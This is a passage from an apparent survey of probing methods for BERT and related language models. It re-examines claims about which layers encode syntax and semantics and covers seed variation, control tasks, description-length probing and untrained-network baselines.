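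Niu and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which assigns each task a different layer so as to maximise the product of the ten accuracies. The correlation between syntax and semantics then almost disappears.

| Tasks | How each task gets its layer | Agreeing pairs | Conflicting pairs | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | Best layer | 24 | 3 | 0.596 |
| Syntactic and semantic only | Best layer | 8 | 3 | 0.269 |
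| All ten | One task per layer | 24 | 7 | 0.455 |
| Syntactic and semantic only | One task per layer | 8 | 7 | 0.049 |

These coefficients look slightly worse than they are, because τ cannot reach 1 when so many tasks share a group. If every task had a different best layer, a perfect pipeline would score 0.83 on all ten tasks and 0.73 on the eight without surface tasks. Even so, 0.269 is weak. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight remaining tasks as syntactic, 20 give a correlation at least as high with the same best layers. The two surface tasks, however, have the two lowest best layers of the ten, which would happen only once in 45 times if two tasks were picked at random.

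Eight tasks are too few to show that no order exists, and the test also depends on which layer scores highest when several are nearly tied. On the tense task, whose curve is nearly flat, layer 6 (clearly a middle layer) and layer 11 (clearly a top one) are only 0.3 points apart. τ for syntax and semantics would have been 0.05 if layer 6 had scored highest instead of layer 9, and 0.31 if layer 11 had. The best layer is therefore weak evidence for either Jawahar and colleagues' conclusion or its opposite.

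Like Niu and colleagues, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, object to drawing conclusions from the best-performing layer. They propose measuring how much each layer adds to the one before it. Tenney and colleagues had already measured gains, though cumulative ones.

### Deeper, or just more spread out?

Niu and colleagues re-analysed the pipeline study by putting all eight tasks in pipeline order, with semantic proto-roles and relations last, and computing the Pearson correlation, $r$, between that order and the numbers published for BERT-large. The correlation is 1 or −1 when the points lie on a straight line. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated.

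| Compared with pipeline order | r | p |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of gravity of the mixing weights | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| How far the gains depart from an even spread over the layers | −0.869 | 0.005 |

So the two measurements that Tenney and colleagues reported as agreeing give very different correlations, probably in part because of the choice of tasks. Proto-roles and relations should come last in this ordering, but their near-even mixing weights keep their centre of gravity around the middle of the network. Tenney and colleagues' sequence stops at coreference, so the weak correlation is stronger evidence against "meaning is at the top" than against the shorter sequence they claimed.

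The expected layer strongly supports the pipeline, but the third row of the table suggests another possible explanation. Tasks later in the pipeline also have gains that are spread more evenly over the network, which by itself raises the expected layer. For example, suppose two tasks in a four-layer model have these invented gains. The first gains 8 points at layer 1 and nothing afterwards, so its expected layer is 1. The second gains 5 points at layer 1 and one point at each later layer, so its expected layer is 14/8, or 1.75. Both tasks gain most at layer 1, but the second task's smaller gains at later layers raise its expected layer.

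Niu and colleagues report something close to this. The gains for all eight tasks peak in the first four layers, and for six of them in the very first. They compare the expected layer to torque, since a small gain at a high layer can count as much as a large gain at a low one. They also found that gains are more spread out for harder tasks (r = −0.879), so "deeper", "harder" and "more spread out" describe these tasks almost interchangeably, and eight data points are too few to separate them.

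Their more basic objection is that layer numbers are ordinal, meaning they give the order of the layers but not the distance between them. The step from layer 2 to layer 3 may change the vectors much more than the step from 20 to 21, so they call averaging the numbers a "statistical fallacy". That seems too strong, because a layer number is also a count of processing steps, and "on average after six steps" is meaningful. But the average can't show that a task with an expected layer of 8 needs twice as much processing as one with an expected layer of 4.

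Niu and colleagues also used an alternative measure that needs no averaging. They ranked the 24 gains for each task from largest to smallest and used Kendall's τ to compare the ranks with depth. A high value means that the large gains come early. Tenney and colleagues had published the gains only as histograms without labelled values, so Niu and colleagues could tell which bars were taller but could not recover the scores.

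| Task, in pipeline order | τ between rank of gain and depth |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Named entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

The trend is still in the expected direction (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), but most of it comes from the tasks at its two ends, parts of speech and relations. Without them, the correlation across the other six tasks is about −0.44. By this measure, the gains for coreference, supposedly the last step of the pipeline, come earlier than those for constituents, the second step.

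Niu and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a pipeline is inconclusive, and that it fits equally well with "stripes of surface, syntactic and semantic information" running side by side through all the layers. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) gives some independent support for the stripes. The study identified the individual numbers in the hidden states (the "neurons") that mattered most for each linguistic task and counted how many came from each layer. In BERT they came from every layer, although the last layers still dominated for one task, whereas in the other models a few layers supplied most of them. If that holds generally, BERT is a strange standard for where information should be found, because its information is less localised than that of the other models.

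The pipeline itself may also be a poor standard for comparison. Niu and colleagues note that the pioneers of machine translation wanted each stage of analysis to pass on as much ambiguity as possible. The strict version, in which each stage resolves its ambiguities before the next begins, dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s, and its users soon began to excuse it as a convenient simplification.

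### The GridLoc probe

Measuring how much the old numbers would vary requires new runs, not just recalculation. Niu and colleagues built GridLoc, a probe that treats a sentence as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer, and learns which cells to use. They applied it to the ten tasks of Jawahar and colleagues, with the same BERT model and training settings.

The probe first works through each layer separately. A small recurrent network reads the layer's token vectors in order and gives each token a weight, and the weights for one layer sum to one. The probe uses them to average the tokens into a single vector for that layer:

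$$A^{\text{token},(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w^{\text{token}}\cdot \mathrm{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\big), \qquad \hat{H}^{(\ell)} = \sum_t A_t^{\text{token},(\ell)}\, H_t^{(\ell)}$$

$H^{(\ell)}$ holds the token vectors of layer $\ell$, and $t$ runs over the tokens. The probe then does the same thing across layers, weighting the 12 layer vectors and averaging them into one:

$$A^{\text{layer}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(w^{\text{layer}}\cdot \hat{H}\big), \qquad \tilde{H} = \sum_\ell A_\ell^{\text{layer}}\, \hat{H}^{(\ell)}$$

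A small neural classifier predicts the label from $\tilde{H}$, and training adjusts all the parts together. The researchers then inspect the weights $A$. The main difference from the mixing weights of Tenney and colleagues, which are the same for every sentence, is that GridLoc calculates new weights for each one.

Niu and colleagues trained the probe with 20 random seeds per task and recorded each of the 30 training rounds. They then repeated the Kendall test, using the layer with the highest weight instead of the best-scoring layer. τ was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them, which is the same pattern as in the old scores, but weaker.

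They call the new result more robust because it uses 600 data points per task, but that overstates the sample. The 30 rounds of one run are successive stages of the same probe, so each task has only 20 independent runs. The early rounds also add noise. In the one run they track over time, the layer weights did not settle until about round 15. Including the unsettled rounds probably lowers both coefficients.

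The layer weights varied a good deal from sentence to sentence. The standard deviation of the top-weighted layer was 2.4 layers for the tense task and 0.6 for tree depth. The paper's text puts the spread at a full layer or more in all but two tasks, but its table has four tasks below one, two of them only just. The results also depended on the random seed. On the swapped-words task, one seed gave a standard deviation of 2.2 layers with a cluster of sentences at layer 12, and another gave 0.8 with no such cluster.

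Token position was much steadier. For nine of the ten tasks, the probe concentrated on the same token in nearly every layer, and usually on one that a linguist would have chosen:

- for tense, the verb or the word piece that carries its ending
- for the number of the subject, the subject noun
- for swapped clauses, the conjunction that joins them
- for sentence length, the special marker at the start of the input

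Tree depth was the exception, because there the probe used different words at different layers. On average, prepositions got the most weight at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Since the probe received no part-of-speech labels, Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that it draws on linguistic knowledge in BERT and has not merely learned its training data. The argument is suggestive at best, because English has few prepositions and a probe could recognise "of" or "to" from the word alone.

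### What survives the re-analysis

GridLoc treats attention weights as a measure of importance, which Niu and colleagues acknowledge is disputed. They prefer weights to accuracy partly because accuracy is unstable, yet unstable layer weights are among their own main findings. The probe is also powerful enough that it could combine words BERT has not yet combined, because its recurrent network reads the whole sentence at every layer. This might shift weight towards lower layers. These problems don't make GridLoc worse than the 2019 methods, but when it disagrees with an accuracy curve, it isn't obvious which result to trust.

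Surface tasks separate from the rest in the accuracies of Jawahar and colleagues, in the stricter assignment of one task per layer, and in GridLoc's weights, so the separation does not depend on which method is right. The evidence comes from only two surface tasks, sentence length and which words occur. Researchers running a new study can reasonably expect such properties to peak in BERT's lower layers.

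These ten tasks do not provide comparable support for an order between syntax and semantics. The status of the finer sequence reported by Tenney and colleagues is less certain, because Niu and colleagues never ran GridLoc on the edge-probing tasks. They showed that the published numbers have a second explanation, but not that the sequence fails to reappear.

*Derivational Probing* comes closer to a new test, although it covers only syntax. It trained structural probes on BERT-base and BERT-large with five seeds each, using 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, and calculated an expected layer for different parts of the syntax tree. In both models and all four sentence patterns tested, links inside small phrases, such as the subject or object, had lower expected layers than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents.

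Both sets of links come from the same trees and probes, so the comparison avoids much of the difficulty of ranking unlike tasks. But it still uses the expected layer, so a longer tail of small gains could produce the same result. Distance could also explain it. In "The concert caused a major stir", the object noun is three words from its verb, while "The" is next to "concert". Slobodkin and colleagues had already shown that the amount of text an example spans can change the order of whole tasks.

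### Probe seeds and data samples

A repeated probing experiment can give different results because the probe starts from different random weights, the sentences are different, or the language model comes from a different training run. Researchers often report only the first kind of variation because it is the easiest to measure.

A probe's random seed usually makes little difference to its score when there is plenty of data. In a pilot for *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023), a study of syntax probes on sentences with randomly substituted words, the researchers trained probes with three seeds per language and tested each on five freshly sampled sets. The largest standard deviation was 0.35 points, far too small to explain a drop like the 15 points that invented words caused in an earlier study of BERT-type models.

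Probe accuracy can vary widely between seeds when the dataset is small. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports probe accuracy on seven current models, with three probe seeds each. The standard deviation was zero for one model and 6.4 points for another, Gemma-4 E4B Base, whose three probes scored 60.4, 47.9 and 62.5. All the scores in that comparison are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a test set of about 48 items. On a set that small, one item changes the score by about two points, so a peak two points above its neighbour is not evidence of a real difference.

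GridLoc's layer weights shifted between seeds on tasks where several layers score almost equally well. On such tasks, a probe can move from one layer to another without losing accuracy, so error bars on accuracy do not show how much a task's position among the layers might vary.

### Training BERT again

Every 2019 result on BERT-base comes from one or two released sets of weights, so new probes of those weights can't show whether a BERT with different starting weights would have its layers organised the same way. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base 25 times with the same recipe, varying the starting weights and the order of the training text. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The researchers released all 25 models, plus 140 snapshots saved during five of the runs. The paper's authors include Tenney, Das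 and Pavlick, who wrote the pipeline paper.

The Multi-Bootstrap is a statistical method released with the models. It draws 25 models at random from the 25, with repeats allowed, draws a test set from the test items in the same way, and calculates the average score. After a thousand rounds, the spread of the averages shows how uncertain the result is, given the limited number of models and test items.

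Sellam and colleagues compared repeated runs of BERT on gender bias in coreference. They froze each BERT and trained a small classifier on its span vectors to link pronouns to nouns, which is essentially an edge probe. They then measured how strongly the classifier's errors correlated with the real share of women and men in 60 occupations. Overall accuracy was 62.6% and varied by only 1.2 points between models, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

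The researchers checked how much of that range came from the classifiers. Averaged over five classifiers per model, the bias had a standard deviation of 0.11 between models, compared with about 0.05 expected if the choice of model made no difference. They then trained 25 more classifiers on each of five models and compared two of these models, whose average correlations were 0.37 and 0.57 (p = 0.009 for the difference). A researcher with only one of these two models would have reported either modest or strong bias, and training more classifiers on it would have increased their confidence without revealing the variation between models.

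The same case study shows that leaving out one source of random variation can make a difference look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing the bias and found a difference of 0.064. Resampling only the models gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053. Resampling both gave p = 0.132, which is only weak evidence of a difference.

The released BERT was also hard to reproduce. Its exact training text is not available, and no single setting matched its performance on every benchmark. New models trained for one million steps, as in the original recipe, matched it on a question-answering benchmark but did worse on a collection of language-understanding tasks. Training for two million steps closed that gap but made the new models 1.9 to 2.9 points better at question answering. Sellam and colleagues describe the original as an apparent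 outlier, so the network behind the reference findings may be slightly unusual among BERT models.

The MultiBERTs paper did not test layer order, although it names "does BERT encode syntax?" as the kind of question its 25 models could help answer. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) did much of that testing in *Subspace Chronicles*. They trained 2,610 linear probes with learned layer weights, covering nine tasks, five of the MultiBERTs and 58 points during training. At the same point in training, a task's centre of gravity varied little between the five models. This is the best evidence so far that the depth at which BERT encodes a task is not peculiar to one set of starting weights.

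The agreement between the five models has two limits. First, near-even layer weights put the centre of gravity about halfway up whatever the seed, so some of the agreement is to be expected. Second, the order the models share is coarser than the pipeline. By the end of training, syntactic and simpler semantic tasks had gathered around the middle layers. Topic classification had moved lower, while sentiment and inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) had moved higher, but the original study included none of these three tasks.

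The order also took a long time to appear. Early in training, all nine tasks relied mostly on the lower half of the network. They then moved to higher layers together and continued to separate until about step 500,000, long after the probe scores for syntax had levelled off. A model whose training ended early could therefore have good syntax scores but no visible order.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also compared the directions in the hidden states that the probes used. An angle of 0° between two probes means that they use the same directions, and 90° means that they share none. Between models with different seeds, the angle for the same task was always above 80°. This is unsurprising, because nothing aligns the dimensions of networks that start from different random weights. In practice, a probe trained on one BERT will not work on another without a map between their hidden states, even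 when both hold the information at the same depth.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small decoders of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Here too, probe scores on seven linguistic tasks changed in much the same way during training whatever the seed. However, two of the ten 410-million-parameter models went wrong during training and ended with clearly lower performance on other benchmarks. Someone who trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of studying a faulty one.

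Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that models differing only in their seed are a small and biased sample of those an architecture can produce, because learning rate, training length and other settings stay fixed. He accepts varying the seed to measure sensitivity to it, but not to claim that one architecture beats another. Of 85 papers he checked, 48 either used a single fixed seed or compared architectures by varying only the seed. The 25 MultiBERTs have this limitation because they all share one training recipe, and the original BERT scored below every one of them on question answering. If a 2019 result about BERT's layers fails to reappear in the MultiBERTs, the cause could be the seed or the changed recipe, and we cannot tell which from the 25 models alone.

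## Control experiments on what a probe's score reflects

Repeating a probing experiment with new seeds and newly trained copies of BERT shows how much the result varies, but not what produces it. A probe may read a label from the hidden states, or it may only identify the word and output the label that word had in training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to output "verb" whenever it gets the vector for "walk". Such a probe could score well on every copy of BERT without showing anything about how BERT represents a word's role in a sentence.

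Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by giving probes meaningless labels, measuring how much training they need, running them on untrained networks, and testing them on sentences where the usual shortcuts fail.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can memorise by giving it a task that requires only memorisation. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how common the real tags are, and relabelled all the training and test sentences with these tags. If "dog" is assigned "adverb", every "dog" in the corpus is labelled an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to identify each word and remember its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never occur in training.

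They built a similar control for syntax, where the real task is to find the word that each word attaches to. In the control, each word in the vocabulary randomly gets one of three rules: it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are results for the first layer of ELMo:

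| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Attachment | Bilinear (one matrix scores each pair of words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Attachment | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

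The three part-of-speech probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can also learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word. Its accuracy of 97.3 is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2. The larger probe could have memorised the real tags, though these results don't show that it did.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the usual way to keep probes simple, but it did not help here. Selectivity for the large part-of-speech probe fell from 4.5 to 4.1. The edge probes of Tenney and colleagues use dropout and a hidden layer of 256 units, so they are probably closer to the unselective probes in the table than to the linear one. Their expected layer is partly protected from this problem because it leaves out examples that the probe gets right from the word alone, but their mixing weights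 are not.

Anyone repeating the method needs to draw one random label per word and use it for every occurrence of that word. If each occurrence of "dog" were given its own random label, no probe could do better on the test sentences than by guessing the most common label, and all probes would look highly selective. The short description in *Understanding AI from the Inside* omits this detail and mentions only random labels for inputs.

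The control also has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes two current decoders. Its control assigns random labels by position instead of by word, because its probes could have exploited position.

### When selectivity changes the ranking of layers

Earlier studies found that part of speech is easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang confirmed this with a linear probe, which scored 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first), because the control task was harder on that layer. They suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from word identity, which is easier to recover close to the input.

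An untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors reached an accuracy of 96.3, almost as high as the second layer, with a selectivity of 20.6. The selectivity scores suggest that the second layer did learn something about parts of speech, since its probe reached about the same accuracy with less help from word identity. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer learned almost nothing about them.

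The same confound could affect BERT, where part-of-speech information reportedly appears in earlier layers than other linguistic information. If word identity is also easiest to read from BERT's lower layers, that result may partly reflect which words are in the sentence rather than any analysis of it. ELMo is a different kind of network, so this remains a hypothesis until someone runs the control on each of BERT's layers.

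Selectivity has its own weakness, the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through prompts to the language model instead of a separate classifier. It scored 74.5% on the part-of-speech control, 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That made it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The control score was probably high because the model's own vectors encode word identity very well, and a control task requires little else.

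### Counting bits instead of errors

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort is needed to achieve a probe's score. It treats probing as a communication problem. Alice and Bob both have a model's hidden states for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

Without a probe, encoding one of $K$ possible labels takes $\log_2 K$ bits, so 10,000 labels from 16 classes take 40,000 bits. If Alice and Bob share a probe, each label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. A label takes one bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when $p$ is 0.99.

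Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so a fair count has to include the cost of giving him one. Online coding does this without sending the probe itself:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price.
2. Both train the same probe, from the same random seed, on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to send the next, larger block more cheaply.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels have arrived.

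The total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} -\log_2 p_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $B$ is the number of blocks, and $p_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $b-1$ blocks gives to the correct label $y_j$ when it sees the hidden state $x_j$. Voita and Titov used 11 blocks, which ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time.

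Here is an invented example with three blocks and two representations, A and B:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 4 | 400 | 4 | 400 |
| 101–1,000 | 100 labels | 1 | 900 | 2.5 | 2,250 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 1,000 labels | 0.3 | 2,700 | 0.6 | 5,400 |
| All | | | 4,000 | | 8,050 |

Probes trained on all 10,000 labels might be equally accurate on A and B. The description length still favours A, because a probe learns the labels from A with fewer examples. To compare datasets of different sizes, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, report compression, the full price divided by the price actually paid:

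$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{L}$$

$N$ is the number of labels. In the example, compression is 40,000/4,000 = 10 for A and about 5 for B. A value of 1 means the representation did not help.

Voita and Titov applied online coding to the part-of-speech task and control task of Hewitt and Liang, using a probe with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Real task: accuracy (%) | Control: accuracy (%) | Real task: thousand bits | Control: thousand bits |
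|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take about 1.7 times as many bits to encode because the probe can only learn them word by word. A second method, variational coding, counts the probe's weights directly in the total bits and removes units the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real task, and 272 and 260 for the control task.

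Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48 on layer 1 and 97.31 on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38 and 97.48, which reverses the order. Description length was shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 with every seed tested.

However, the better ELMo layer for parts of speech depends on the control. Layer 1 has the shorter code, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Anything that makes the tags easier to predict, including word identity, shortens the code, while selectivity falls when a layer's words are easy to identify. Researchers who plan to compare layers should therefore choose the measure before they see the results.

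Compression is also a poor way to compare tasks. On ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov report a compression of 15.1 for dependencies and 4.0 for coreference, even though a dependency label took more bits to encode (about 0.36) than a coreference label (about 0.25). Coreference compresses less only because a yes-or-no label takes one bit uncompressed, compared with 5.6 bits for one of 49 dependency labels.

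### Can a representation add information?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Researchers often describe probing as measuring how much linguistic information a model's vectors contain. Taken literally, that amount is the same for every model and can be determined without a probe.

The argument uses mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another:

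$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$T$ is a label, such as a part of speech, and $R$ is the representation. $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known.

BERT calculates its vectors from the sentence $S$ and nothing else. A calculation can lose information about the label but cannot add any, so the vectors contain at most as much as the sentence. Conversely, two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, because the vectors consist of real numbers with endless possible values. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore work back from the vectors to the sentence, which means that nothing has been lost either:

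$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \geq I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The proof holds whether or not the network is trained, and it holds for any single layer that still gives different sentences different vectors. If a layer curve plotted information, it would be a flat line at the same height for every such network.

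Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is no real difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, since it gives the best estimate of the information. They also object to choosing probes for their selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words, so selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising words, since human speakers do it too.

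The usual reply is that probes measure how easy information is to extract. An encrypted book contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation and urge the field to define ease of extraction properly, but do not attempt a definition themselves. Description length is one such definition, because it counts the examples or probe weights needed to recover the labels. The layer studies of BERT make sense only under this interpretation. The claim that "syntax is in the middle layers" has to mean that a certain kind of probe, with a certain amount of training data, extracts syntax most easily from those layers.

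The same paper compares a multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in 11 languages. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 deep probes and kept the best. BERT gave more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five languages. It gave more information about the grammatical relation between two words in all 11, with the largest gain, 12%, in English.

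That percentage is small because it is a share of all the uncertainty about the label, most of which the word itself removes. In English, the uncertainty about the relation is 4.48 bits. FastText leaves 1.00 bit and BERT leaves 0.45, so context removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains once the word is known. For English parts of speech, context reduces the remaining uncertainty from 0.39 to 0.23 bits, or by about 41%.

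In Turkish, BERT appeared to contain 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech than fastText. In theory, it can't contain less, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of training a good enough probe on limited data. So even the strongest probes they could train partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

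### Untrained networks as a baseline

A simpler control is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues (2023), in *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape*, did this for a modified BERT, which they also trained on the British National Corpus (about 100 million words). The last column shows the trained model's gain over the untrained score, as a share of the gain needed to reach a perfect 100.

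| Task | Untrained | Trained | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 69.9 | 97.9 | 28 | 93% |
| Dependencies | 66.3 | 95.0 | 29 | 85% |
| Semantic roles | 70.9 | 92.4 | 22 | 74% |
| Named entities | 73.2 | 95.8 | 23 | 84% |
| Coreference | 85.6 | 95.3 | 10 | 67% |

Raw scores are therefore not comparable across tasks. A score of 86 would be well above the untrained baseline for parts of speech, but an untrained network reaches 86 on coreference. The trained score is higher for coreference than for semantic roles, although training contributed less than half as much to it. The untrained coreference score is high partly because most of the test pairs are not coreferent. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) puts the share at 78%, so a probe that always answered "no" would be 78% accurate.

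A random baseline's score depends heavily on which weights are random. Voita and Titov's baseline scored 95.7 on parts of speech, compared with 70 for that of Samuel and colleagues. Voita and Titov randomised only ELMo's upper layers and kept its trained word vectors, which score 91.3 on their own. A trained model's gain over their baseline therefore reflects only what the upper layers learned, while its gain over Samuel and colleagues' baseline reflects everything the network learned. A paper that reports only "a random baseline" could mean either, and on this task the two differ by about 26 points.

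Description length separates trained and random layers more clearly than accuracy does. For constituents, accuracy was 75.9 with word vectors alone, 77.6 with a random first layer and 86.4 with the trained first layer. The random layer hardly shortened the word vectors' code, from 1,149 to 1,081 thousand bits, while the trained layer halved it to 570 thousand. Coreference was an exception under variational coding, which gave the random second layer a slightly shorter code than the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 thousand bits). Online coding gave the trained layer the shorter code (55 against 65 thousand bits).

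*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that every claim about a network's internals needs a baseline of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they deliberately did not correct for the large number of tests, they found activity related to the people's emotions using standard statistics. The paper repeats the demonstration by running 300 film reviews through a BERT with random weights. Some of the network's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

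A correction for multiple tests would remove most such correlations, but not an effect that is large compared with chance and no larger than the effect in an untrained network. The paper therefore proposes testing findings against an untrained network as the null hypothesis. Applied to probing, this test eliminated some false discoveries and made many effects considerably smaller.

The proposal also covers networks with only some layers randomised, partly trained networks, and randomly rotated hidden states. Each of these suits a different claim. For instance, a network with trained word vectors and one random layer would show whether that layer contributed anything of its own. Rotation is useful for claims about individual neurons but not for most of the results on BERT's layers, because a linear probe scores the same on rotated vectors.

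### Test sets that reward memory

An untrained network may do well because the test is easy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra searched 17 edge-probing datasets for test items that a probe could answer from memory because the same word or phrase had occurred in training with only one label. By their count, this applied to 98% of the part-of-speech test items in OntoNotes, which Tenney and colleagues used. That figure seems too high for English, where many common words take more than one tag, so their filter may also remove some ambiguous words. Still, most of the test words clearly appeared in training.

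They trained probes on the top layer of BERT-base and of an untrained copy, then removed the memorisable items from the test set and scored the same probes again. The gaps before filtering in this table are calculated from the filtered scores and the percentage drops in their paper.

| Task | Memorisable items | Trained, filtered | Untrained, filtered | Gap before filtering | Gap after filtering |
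|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 98% | 83.0 | 28.0 | 17 | 55 |
| Named entities | 71% | 84.6 | 38.5 | 30 | 46 |
| Constituents | 45% | 70.6 | 49.0 | 19 | 22 |
| Dependencies | 38% | 80.6 | 42.4 | 28 | 38 |
| Semantic roles | 32% | 80.3 | 51.1 | 25 | 29 |
| Relations | 3% | 65.0 | 26.0 | 39 | 39 |

Both networks lose accuracy on most tasks, but the untrained one usually loses far more. The gap between them more than triples on parts of speech, where nearly the whole test was memorisable, and stays the same on relations, where almost none of it was. This is good evidence that the untrained network's high scores came from memorised words, and that BERT provides something else when memorisation doesn't help. However, the part-of-speech result rests on only about 4,100 of the 212,000 test items, and those are mostly unusual.

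The pattern does not hold for every task. On a set of difficult pronouns, a linear probe scored 48.4 on BERT and 49.7 on the untrained copy, so neither did better than guessing. When the task was to decide whether two words are syntactically linked at all, the gap between the two models was about seven points with or without the filter. The study used only the top layer, so it does not show whether filtering would change which layer scores highest on a task.

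Ray Choudhury and Kalra infer that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets, since an ordinary probe separates trained from untrained networks once the test is fair. They add that the theoretical code length of a simple probe depends on how many weights and training examples it has, not on the vectors. That formula assumes a lot of data and a simple model. Voita and Titov, who used probes with hidden layers, measured very different probe code lengths for real and random labels. Filtering is easier to explain and replicate, but on some tasks it discards most of the test data, while description length uses all of it.

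### Nonsense words and controlled sentences

A syntax probe can still rely on meaning when familiar words are removed from the test. In "the dog chased the ball", a probe could guess that "dog" goes with "chased" because dogs chase things. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* removed such clues by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The replacements came from a set of 1,361 invented words with regular English endings, and each matched the grammatical form of the word it replaced, so the syntax tree stayed the same.

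The researchers trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT), and tested them on both the normal and the nonsense versions. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The other, the perceptron probe, learns the same kind of distance but is trained directly to get the tree's links right. The perceptron probe produced the average drop of 15.4 points, although on the nonsense sentences BERT still recovered 20.4 points more links than word vectors with position information.

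The structural probe did worse. The researchers compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree shape for each sentence length. On normal sentences, BERT's rank correlation with the true distances was 0.078 higher than the baseline's. On nonsense sentences, this advantage fell by 53%, to 0.037. RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 that results from linking each word to the next.

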